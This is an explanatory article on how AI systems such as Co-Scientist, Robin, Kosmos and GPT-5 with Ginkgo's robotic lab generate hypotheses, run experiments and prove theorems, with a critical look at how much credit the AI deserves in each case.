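The team tested drugs against all five targets on *organoids*, small three-dimensional clusters of liver tissue they grew from human stem cells. They added a protein that causes fibrosis, together with one of the drugs, and measured scarring with a microscope. They could do this because the organoids' collagen-producing cells glowed.

| Target | Who chose it | Drugs tested | Result |
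|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762 and ZEN-3694 | All three blocked fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction in fibrosis, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction in fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction in fibrosis |

The tests of the four successful drugs used at least three batches of organoids, with more than 30 organoids per treatment at each measurement. That is good evidence that the drugs work in this model. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, also increased the number of normal liver cells in organoids exposed to the scarring protein.

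The evidence that Co-Scientist is better than a human expert at choosing targets is much weaker, because there were only five targets. If two of the five worked and the AI's three had been assigned at random, both would have been among those three 30 percent of the time. Peltz chose EZH2 because drugs that block it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The drugs may have failed here because the mouse results don't apply to people, or because the organoids lack something that matters in a real liver.

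People also narrowed the problem in advance. Peltz told PsyPost in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the results came from a single, carefully prepared prompt, with instructions to focus on epigenomic effects and on experiments with his organoids. The team added the drugs at the same time as the scarring protein, so the experiment tested whether the drugs could prevent fibrosis, but most patients who need treatment already have scar tissue.

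### A question with an unpublished answer

Testing a hypothesis can take years. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait by giving Co-Scientist a question whose answer biologists had already found but not yet published.

The question was how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another, got into so many different species of bacteria. They travel in a protein shell, much as a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) does. But they need tails from phages to inject their DNA into a cell, and a tail usually fits only certain bacteria. A team at Imperial College London, led by José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, had found that cf-PICIs can use tails from different kinds of phage, which lets them enter different hosts.

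Co-Scientist returned five explanations within two days and ranked this one first. Penadés's team had taken most of a decade to reach the same answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he was so surprised that he emailed Google to check whether it had seen his files, which it hadn't.

Comparing two days with a decade is somewhat unfair, because the team spent much of the decade on experiments to prove the answer. Without those experiments, nobody would have known that the first of Co-Scientist's five explanations was correct. Still, having the right idea at the start could have saved the team years of pursuing other explanations.

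Co-Scientist also had a lot of help. It received the research question, the introduction to the unpublished paper and the list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). It also had the team's 2023 paper, which already described how these elements take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said, in an article reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2025).

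Perhaps Co-Scientist found the answer because it didn't account for the limitation that had held the researchers back. Not knowing what is supposed to be impossible can help an outsider, but it will also produce many wrong answers. Still, the right answer can't have been too obvious, because Penadés said his team had tried other AI systems and none of them found it. Some failed even when they had the paper that described it.

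Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised to see AI create new knowledge by combining existing information. But she worried that other scientists couldn't easily repeat such a resource-intensive study without working with Google. The *Nature* paper has since made the agents' prompts public, so outsiders can at least examine the method.

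### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin does more of the research loop than Co-Scientist did in these studies, because it also analyses the experimental data and uses the results to plan the next round. Of its three agents, Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code.

FutureHouse's team gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, with a laboratory test for each. An LLM then ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked one concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows and digests debris from light-sensing cells. This process, called *phagocytosis*, weakens with age and is especially poor in people with macular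 degeneration. Robin proposed looking for a drug that would strengthen it.

After another review of about 400 papers, Robin suggested 30 candidates, and the team tested the top five. Robin had recommended feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they were easier to get, and measured how many the cells swallowed. One candidate, Y-27632, increased uptake. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK, which affects the cell's internal skeleton.

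Robin suggested following this up with RNA sequencing, which shows how active each gene is. The researchers did the experiment, and Finch found that ABCA1 was about three times as active as usual in treated cells. The gene makes a pump that removes cholesterol and other fats from cells, so it could itself be a drug target. A human analysis gave similar results. But Ghareeb and colleagues note that the change might not be specific to Y-27632, since anything that makes cells swallow more debris might have the same effect.

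Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs. The team tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor. Ripasudil is already approved in Japan to treat glaucoma, which makes it a more practical candidate than Y-27632 for use in the eye.

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis gave a 1.75-fold increase. The analysis requires judgement about which cells to count, and Finch can give different answers when it runs twice on the same data. Robin can run Finch ten times and look for a consensus, which helps with random variation but not with a mistake that most of the runs share. Finch also needed carefully written prompts from specialists to give reliable results.

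Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) added another candidate, the experimental drug KL001, in the May 2026 version of *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. They say that Robin proposed using it to improve phagocytosis by changing the cells' circadian rhythm, their internal daily clock. This version also includes tests on primary human retinal cells, which come more directly from human tissue than a standard laboratory cell line. These tests make the result more convincing, but it is still a result in cells.

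### Kosmos and the accuracy of AI interpretations

Finch's figure for ripasudil is a reason to ask how often these systems get things wrong, which the developers of a later system, Kosmos, tried to measure. Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, where several of Robin's developers work. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. Its agents share their findings in a common record, which helps Kosmos follow a line of research for longer than Robin could. It doesn't do physical experiments.

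In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports without seeing the supporting code or papers. The scientists found that 79.4 percent of the statements were accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for statements about data analysis, 82.1 percent for statements from the literature, and only 57.9 percent for statements that combined the two into an interpretation.

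That last figure matters most for discovery, because a new scientific idea is usually an interpretation. About two in five of the interpretations in these reports were wrong. However, the percentages imply that there were only 19 interpretations, of which 11 were accurate, so the true rate could be quite different.

In one case, Kosmos analysed unpublished data from mice in which cooling had protected the brain from injury. It reached the same conclusion as the original researchers: cooling mainly affected how the brain makes and recycles nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also inferred that the brain was recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. The data couldn't show whether this was right, because they recorded the amount of each chemical but not how fast it was being made.

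Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries. Three of them reproduced findings that other scientists had already made, and four added something new, including a possible mechanism of ageing in neurons and statistical evidence that the protein SOD2 may reduce heart scarring.

Their estimate of the time saved is less reliable. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and performs 166 data analyses. At 15 minutes a paper and two hours an analysis, a person would need about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. But a good scientist might reach the same conclusion with far fewer papers and analyses. The academic groups that worked with Kosmos thought its findings would have taken them about six months. That's still a guess about work they didn't do, but it's a better measure because it's based on the results.

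### How original are the ideas?

Some people said Robin's ripasudil proposal was obvious in retrospect, and they have a point. Scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a different form of the disease. When the FutureHouse team looked into where Robin's idea came from, they found that its literature search included a paper showing that the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in human retinal cells. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* tested ripasudil itself on human retinal cells as a way to limit scarring in macular degeneration.

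Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, welcomed the criticism. He told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people who call the idea obvious must find it believable, and that helping patients is what matters in the end. The team agreed that the idea wasn't a "move 37", a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

White is right that a treatment can be valuable without being surprising. Dabrafenib's effect on hearing looks obvious now too, but it went unnoticed for a decade. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had previously proposed using ROCK inhibitors' effect on phagocytosis to treat dry macular degeneration. But White's defence depends on the drug working in patients, and nobody knows yet whether it does.

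Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin as straightforward claims that "this drug will work for that". This criticism matters for forecasts of rapid progress such as Amodei's, which depends on broadly useful tools like CRISPR. A new use for vorinostat or ripasudil could help a lot of people without making the rest of biology any faster. One Kosmos discovery, a new method of analysing data, is closer to what Amodei has in mind, but it isn't a new way to measure or alter living cells.

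Newer models may do better. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, all of which were out of date by the time the *Nature* papers appeared. But better models may not completely remove the trade-off that Google DeepMind describes between originality and reliability, in which more original suggestions are more often wrong and more reliable ones tend to be things people already half know.

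When hypotheses are more adventurous, it also takes more experiments to find the few that are right. Google DeepMind now has a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and is paying independent scientists to test ideas they develop with Co-Scientist.

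## How far can AI run a laboratory by itself?

Robin could plan the next round of experiments, but it needed people to carry them out. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had connected its GPT-5 language model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed the experiments, the robots ran them, and the results went back to GPT-5. After six months, the project had found a way to make a test protein for 40 percent less than the best published cost. The two companies documented the work in enough detail to show which parts GPT-5 did and which people did.

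### Making proteins without living cells

Companies usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells and growing the cells. *Cell-free protein synthesis* uses only the cells' machinery. Researchers break open bacteria and keep the liquid from inside, called the *lysate*. They add DNA that encodes the protein, plus amino acids, salts, an energy source and a buffer to control acidity. The mixture then makes the protein. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the method is useful for testing many proteins quickly, but that the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

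GPT-5 had to find the mixture that made protein at the lowest cost per gram. The test protein, sfGFP, glows green, so the amount a mixture has made can be calculated from its brightness, which an instrument measures. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that there is usually no right answer to check an experimental design against. In this experiment, the glow provided a quick and clear score.

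The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. The earlier best result came from the laboratory of the bioengineer Michael Jewett. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture that costs $1,676 a litre and yields 2.4 grams per litre, or about $698 per gram. The best mixture from the GPT-5 project cost $422 per gram.

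### From a design to a robot

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. GPT-5 designs a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. A plate holds 78 different mixtures, each repeated in four wells, as well as controls and known amounts of sfGFP.
2. A validation program checks the design. It rejects plates that lack the right controls, use unavailable ingredients or call for volumes that the robots can't dispense.
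3. Ginkgo's software turns the approved design into robot instructions. The machines mix the ingredients, keep the plate at 30°C for about 20 hours and measure the glow.
4. GPT-5 receives the results, analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs the next batch.

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' programs, and GPT-5 in effect filled in a very detailed form. This helps explain why only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. The team also asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as were needed, because some failed the validation check.

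One of the two flawed plates had too much liquid in its wells because GPT-5 had tried to make room for extra ingredients. Scientific American reports what seems to be the same mistake, describing it as a negative amount of water, and says the technicians noticed it but ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume. For the other plate, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars.

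### What changed in each round

The team numbered the rounds from 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | Different mixtures | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no data or example recipes | First working mixtures |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used the results of Step 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | People added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
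| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got a computer, internet access, more laboratory data and the Jewett laboratory's paper; people improved the lysate and DNA | A large improvement in both |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | GPT-5 used the results of Step 3 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The team selected designs by scoring GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria | Similar cost per litre, much higher yield |

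The mixtures in the table add up to 28,008. Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 for the same 480 plates, but elsewhere in the paper they report 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, and the announcement also gives a figure of over 36,000. Neither document explains the difference. The larger figure may include plates from outside the six steps, but the cost result doesn't depend on that figure.

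At first, the measurements were unreliable. GPT-5 flagged in its notebook that yields varied by more than 40 percent between wells that should have been identical. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17 percent.

Until Step 3, GPT-5 saw only the protein yields, so it couldn't directly tell a bad recipe from a good one that a robot had dispensed badly. From Step 3 on, it also received records of dispensing errors, control measurements and actual incubation times. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, calls physical experiments the strongest check on an AI's ideas because a measurement doesn't depend on the AI's confidence, but it notes that any system can only report what its sensors were built to detect.

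GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a batch of results and propose new experiments. Six cycles, each with an hour of analysis and a 20-hour reaction, would take about five days, but the project took six months. The rest of the time presumably went on running hundreds of plates and on everything people did between rounds, so a faster model would have saved very little time.

### What people did

Smith and colleagues say that human intervention was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That covers the routine running of the plates, but the project as a whole needed much more:

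- Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols and the software that connected GPT-5 to the laboratory.
- Eight people prepared the lysate, which meant growing bacteria in fermenters, washing them and breaking them open. Others mixed the stock solutions.
- Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, and six monitored the laboratory remotely.
- Staff fixed the dispensing problems.
- They bought the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, when a supplier sold them. Most of the enzymes it wanted were unavailable, so nobody tested those ideas.
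- After Step 2, they switched to a different DNA template and improved how they made the lysate.
- At Step 3, the team gave GPT-5 the Jewett laboratory's paper, which had just appeared as a preprint.
- People tested the most promising mixtures again by hand in small tubes.

The $422 figure comes from those tubes. More oxygen reaches the mixture in a tube than in the tiny wells of the plates that the robots used, and the cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the plates. The robots therefore searched under conditions quite different from those of the final test, and people had to find out which recipes did well in both.

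### How much of the saving belongs to GPT-5?

A recipe that yields 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram costs about $1,283 a litre, roughly $390 less than the earlier one. Most of that difference has little to do with GPT-5's choices, because lysate and DNA make up more than 90 percent of the earlier mixture's cost and Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both. The earlier mixture was 30 percent lysate. Ginkgo's protocol used 25 percent lysate and a little over half as much DNA in every reaction unless otherwise noted.

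Olsen and colleagues put the cost of their other ingredients at $143 a litre. In the new recipe, the other ingredients cost $26 per gram of protein, or about $79 a litre. The table gives a rough breakdown based on the published figures, applying the changes one at a time.

| Change | Cost per gram after the change | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best recipe | $698 | Jewett's laboratory |
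| Less lysate and DNA | About $561 | The laboratory's protocol |
| Cheaper other ingredients | About $535 | GPT-5 |
| Yield rises from 2.4 to 3.04 grams per litre | $422 | GPT-5's recipe, and possibly the better lysate and new DNA |

By this estimate, GPT-5 was responsible for between a tenth and a half of the saving. Its share could be larger if, without its recipe, using less lysate and DNA would have reduced the yield.

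A direct comparison would have narrowed this range, but the figures for the earlier recipe come from the published report, not from a test with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA. The lack of a direct test may not matter much, because Olsen and colleagues found their recipe worked reliably at three sites. It's also hard to tell what caused the big improvement at Step 3. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that GPT-5 got its new tools and the rival paper at about the same time as the better lysate and DNA.

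Before GPT-5 had access to that paper, it identified the building blocks of RNA as a major expense and suggested cheaper forms of them, along with ribose and potassium phosphate. All of these turned out to be important in the Jewett laboratory's recipe. But several older published recipes already used the cheaper building blocks, so GPT-5 may have been recalling the literature. Such recall is still useful, and a scientist would get credit for it.

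In its own search, the Jewett laboratory tested 1,231 mixtures, about a twenty-fourth as many as GPT-5, with about 175 hours of laboratory work. Its scientists combined their expertise with statistical software and a machine-learning tool, and cut the cost of the ingredients other than lysate and DNA by an average of 95 percent compared with earlier recipes. They had more room for improvement than GPT-5 did, but their result shows that a thoughtful search can cut costs substantially with far fewer experiments.

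The OpenAI project also didn't compare GPT-5 with ordinary optimisation software. King lists *Bayesian optimisation* among the usual ways for self-driving laboratories to choose experiments. Like Eve's software, it uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next tests. With the same robots and 480 plates, it might have found an equally good recipe. An LLM has other advantages, such as suggesting ingredients that nobody put on the list, but the project didn't measure how much these advantages helped.

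The recipes may also work less well for other proteins. The team tried one on twelve more; a standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a second test detected nine. By contrast, Olsen and colleagues made more than 20 proteins with their recipe, including full-length antibodies. Everyone who wrote the GPT-5 paper is a current or former employee of the two companies, but Jewett, whose record they beat, also told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

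The work with GPT-5 is important because it shows that an LLM can manage a long series of real experiments. GPT-5 read noisy data, identified problems and kept producing designs that robots could run, but people gave it the question and a score to improve. This is close to level 3 on King's scale, with a lot of help between rounds.

### Testing hypotheses about yeast

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that tests biological hypotheses instead of improving a recipe. The university announced the system in September 2026, and *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. The system uses an updated version of Eve, King's earlier drug-discovery robot.

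The system's hypotheses come from a logic program and a statistical model, not an LLM. The researchers gave the logic program about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which strains grow poorly in which chemicals. The program looked for patterns in these facts, and the statistical model linked the patterns to measurements of amino acids in yeast cells. For example, strains that are easily harmed by lithium tend to contain less of the amino acid arginine, which suggests testing whether added arginine protects yeast from lithium. The system generated 1,933 hypotheses of this kind.

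An LLM, GPT-4o, then designed the experiments. One agent wrote several plans, another picked the best and a third translated it into a form that machines could follow. The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with a harmful chemical, with an amino acid, with both and with neither. They also tried a different amino acid for comparison, in case any amino acid would have the same effect. A mass spectrometer measured whether the added amino acid had built up inside the cells.

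The researchers report nine hypotheses.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Arginine makes caffeine more harmful | It did |
| Glutamate makes spermine more harmful | It did |
| Glutamate makes formic acid more harmful | It made it less harmful |
| Glutamine protects against acetic acid | It made the acid more harmful |
| Lysine makes a very high sugar concentration more harmful | It protected the yeast |
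| Arginine protects against lithium | Little effect |
| Proline protects against lactic acid | Little effect |
| Aminoadipate protects against formic acid | It gave partial protection |
| Proline makes formic acid more harmful | No sign of this in data from an earlier experiment |

In three cases, the effect went in the predicted direction and was specific to the compound. Only the caffeine result fully matched its hypothesis, because the other two compounds didn't build up in the cells as predicted. The comparison amino acid also made caffeine more harmful, but less so.

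Six of the experiments found a clear effect, and the system had correctly predicted its direction in three of them, as many as would be expected by chance. Six experiments are too few to judge the method, but so far the system seems better at finding effects than at predicting their direction. The wrong predictions were still informative. According to Brunnsåker and colleagues, earlier research offered little direct evidence of a link between lysine and yeast's tolerance of sugar.

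The aminoadipate hypothesis is the best example of a closed loop. After the glutamate prediction failed, software searched the data for chemicals whose levels inside the cells correlated with better growth in formic acid. It picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, and the system tested it. The result was positive, but aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic to yeast. If one has already nearly stopped the cells' growth, adding the other can reduce it only slightly further, which can look like protection.

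People checked every plan for safety, prepared stock solutions and sometimes carried plates or moved files between machines that weren't connected. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system otherwise needed no intellectual input once they had defined its scope. They acknowledge that the hypotheses were simple, and that the LLM sometimes made mistakes with ones that combined several conditions. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King and a colleague say that such systems will for now help scientists rather than replace them.

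### Breakdowns and repairs

Robots can run experiments all night, but they still need people when something goes wrong. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports on a visit to the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, that repeats its cycle of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can halt the work, and the robots can't always restart themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. People also refine the machines and decide what the laboratory should investigate.

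Small failure rates compound over a long procedure. If each step works 99 percent of the time, a 20-step procedure will succeed about 82 percent of the time, and a 100-step procedure only about 37 percent. One dropped lid can ruin a single experiment with many steps, whereas losing a few wells hardly affects a screen of thousands of recipes.

Reliability also depends on how much freedom the AI has, because an AI that invents its own procedures can go wrong in many more ways. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which LLM agents planned work for an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged that only 24.9 percent of 607 protocols could be carried out. GPT-5's plates did far better at Ginkgo, but people had written the protocols and the validation program caught many bad designs.

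Later systems are designed to give AI this freedom with fewer errors. ProtoPilot, described in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), writes the protocol and the code for the machines, with checks at each stage, and revises them based on the results. In laboratory tests, it assembled pieces of DNA, correcting its procedure along the way, and sequencing confirmed some of its products.

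LabApprentice, from the University of Notre Dame, goes further in that it uses ordinary equipment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 controls a robotic arm, looks at the bench through cameras and turns the knob of a hot plate as a person would. It writes its own programs and saves the useful ones. After each step, it records what appears to have happened and then checks this with an instrument, such as a balance.

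In one task, the arm had to pour equal amounts of water into two dishes. It failed to get both amounts right in the first three attempts. Claude then measured how much water kept flowing after it told the arm to stop, and saved a rule to stop earlier. The next two attempts succeeded. In a simpler task, pouring a cup of water, the time fell from about 21 minutes on the first run to under nine on the third, which is still slow.

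The final task was to make and test a gel that conducts electricity. It took 3 hours and 39 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for the human operator, and about two hours of that was heating and stirring. At one point, the arm wasn't holding a lid that Claude thought it had picked up, so Claude found the lid in the camera images and tried again. One of the two gels was as conductive as one the researchers had made by hand, but the other's conductivity was more than 50 percent higher, so the procedure may not give consistent results. Xu and colleagues ran this task only once. An operator stayed nearby to refill containers and change cables, and had to stop a different run after the robot cracked a mould.

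*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that a laboratory can be highly integrated but mechanically narrow, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent. Ginkgo's laboratory is closer to the first type. It can run thousands of reactions, but only those that fit on its plates. LabApprentice can handle a beaker and a hot plate, but it does one thing at a time. Neither project combined the volume and flexibility that an AI principal investigator would need.

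More robotic laboratories are becoming available. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside researchers, with prices starting at $39 per run. It is also building a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy in Washington State, which should be working by 2030.

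## Can AI choose good questions and judge its results?

GPT-5 designed thousands of reactions for Ginkgo's robots, but people gave it the question and a score to improve, as is still usual. According to *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, the human role can now shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the AI and supervising it, though defining objectives and supervising are most of a principal investigator's job.

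To direct research, an AI would need *research taste*, the ability to pick questions and approaches that turn out to matter. It would also need to judge its own results and recognize when an exciting one is a mistake. Taste is hard to test because it can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Judging results is easier to test, and in mathematics a computer can do most of the judging.

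### Proofs that a computer can check

In 1991, the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture. Waves can focus very sharply, as light does under a magnifying glass, but the conjecture says that extreme focusing can't last, so a wave is usually much less concentrated than at its worst. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension. Its proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which people had proved in three dimensions the year before. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), Yang Liang's report for the Chinese site DoNews, explains that the key step was a new auxiliary equation.

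A day later, OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI proof, about the equations for fluid flow, that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

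Checking AI-written proofs used to be much slower. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. AI has since become good at translating ordinary proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes this as a change to mathematics itself.

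### Cheap tests and expensive ones

A quick, reliable test lets a system succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Suppose an AI has 5,000 ideas for a proof and five of them work. Lean rejects the other 4,995, and the failures waste only computing time.

Now suppose the 5,000 ideas are about biology. An experiment passes a right idea 80 percent of the time and a wrong idea 5 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if the AI keeps retesting the ideas that pass.

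| Tests passed | Right ideas left | Wrong ideas left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| One | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Two | 3.2 | 12.5 | 20% |
| Three | 2.6 | 0.6 | 80% |

After one test, nearly all the apparent discoveries are wrong. Getting to a list that is mostly right takes about 5,270 experiments. A robot like Adam could start that many yeast growth experiments in under a week, but running that many mouse studies would be impractical. Retesting removes only random errors. If a contaminated ingredient makes a wrong idea look right, it will probably do so in every retest.

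A scientist with good taste would reject most of the 4,995 wrong ideas before any experiments. Taste therefore matters most when tests are expensive, and an AI can do very well in mathematics without much of it.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review by Marinka Zitnik and colleagues, makes a similar comparison. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved on results that had stood for decades in mathematics and the search for better computer programs, but in biomedicine each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

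The difference also affects how AI learns. A model can repeatedly attempt a proof, find out whether it is correct and adjust. Zitnik and colleagues write that biomedical systems will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. In the research they envisage, AI reviews hypotheses as results come in and records which result bears on which hypothesis, but scientists still choose the experiments.

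### Who picked the problems?

Mathematicians posed the famous problems that AI has solved. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had asked this question in 1946, and generations of mathematicians had since judged it worth answering.

The models did have to find an approach, which also takes taste. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a limit on how often players who share quantum entanglement can win many copies of a game at once, but he left a stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem about a month before OpenAI produced a proof, and it made little progress. OpenAI's proof continues from where his 2016 proof stopped, using techniques that he thinks specialists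 in other areas of mathematics probably knew collectively. He found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

Knowing which approach is promising can be valuable enough to cause disputes. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of starting work on the fluid-flow problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations.

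People also do much of the work of interpreting proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In physics, Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked with GPT-6 Astra on a way to define the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* credits Astra with helping to turn the idea into a detailed proof.

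### Research with a score, and research with a reviewer

Other AI research systems besides Co-Scientist and Robin appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026) discusses two that automate computer-based research: Google's Empirical Research Assistant (ERA) and The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners.

ERA writes scientific software. A person supplies a problem, data and a way to score solutions. An LLM then writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and a search procedure selects which version to modify next. In a 2025 preprint, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues report that ERA found 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better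 than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

These are useful tools for biologists, and the scores make them easy to compare with human work. But a person chose each score, and that choice is a large part of the scientific judgement. When a search tests thousands of programs on the same data, some will also score well because they happen to fit quirks in that data.

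The AI Scientist automates more steps, all within machine learning. It proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper, which an automated reviewer then grades. For an outside opinion, the developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Yamada, Lange and colleagues report in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) that one paper got an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. They withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers.

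One success in three is respectable, but workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does. Reviewers also mostly judge a paper's claims and rarely rerun its code. Ying lists hallucinations, silent errors and results that others can't reproduce among the persistent problems of such systems.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested AI agents on the whole process from idea to paper and concluded that an AI reviewer can't be trusted on its own. Reviewers who had the materials behind the papers as well as the papers themselves found three types of failure. More computing power wouldn't have helped much.

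### How could researchers test taste?

A direct way to test a model's research taste would be to show it pairs of proposals, ask which proposal in each pair is better, and compare its answers with those of experts.

Such a test would need many pairs. With 100 pairs, random choices would match the experts' choices on 50 on average, and on 60 or more about 3 percent of the time. If researchers tested a dozen models that chose at random, at least one would score 60 or more nearly 30 percent of the time.

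The test would also measure only agreement with experts, who don't always agree with each other and can't be sure which proposals would succeed. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. Comparing the model's choices with the results of the research would be fairer, but a laboratory that has to choose between two proposals rarely carries out both.

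### Epoch's tests of real research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. In the first round, six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

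Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each averaging 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a person who handed in such work would have to redo it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

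In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the data already contained evidence of the fault. This is the same kind of mistake as blaming a hypothesis when an experiment fails because of a leaking gasket.

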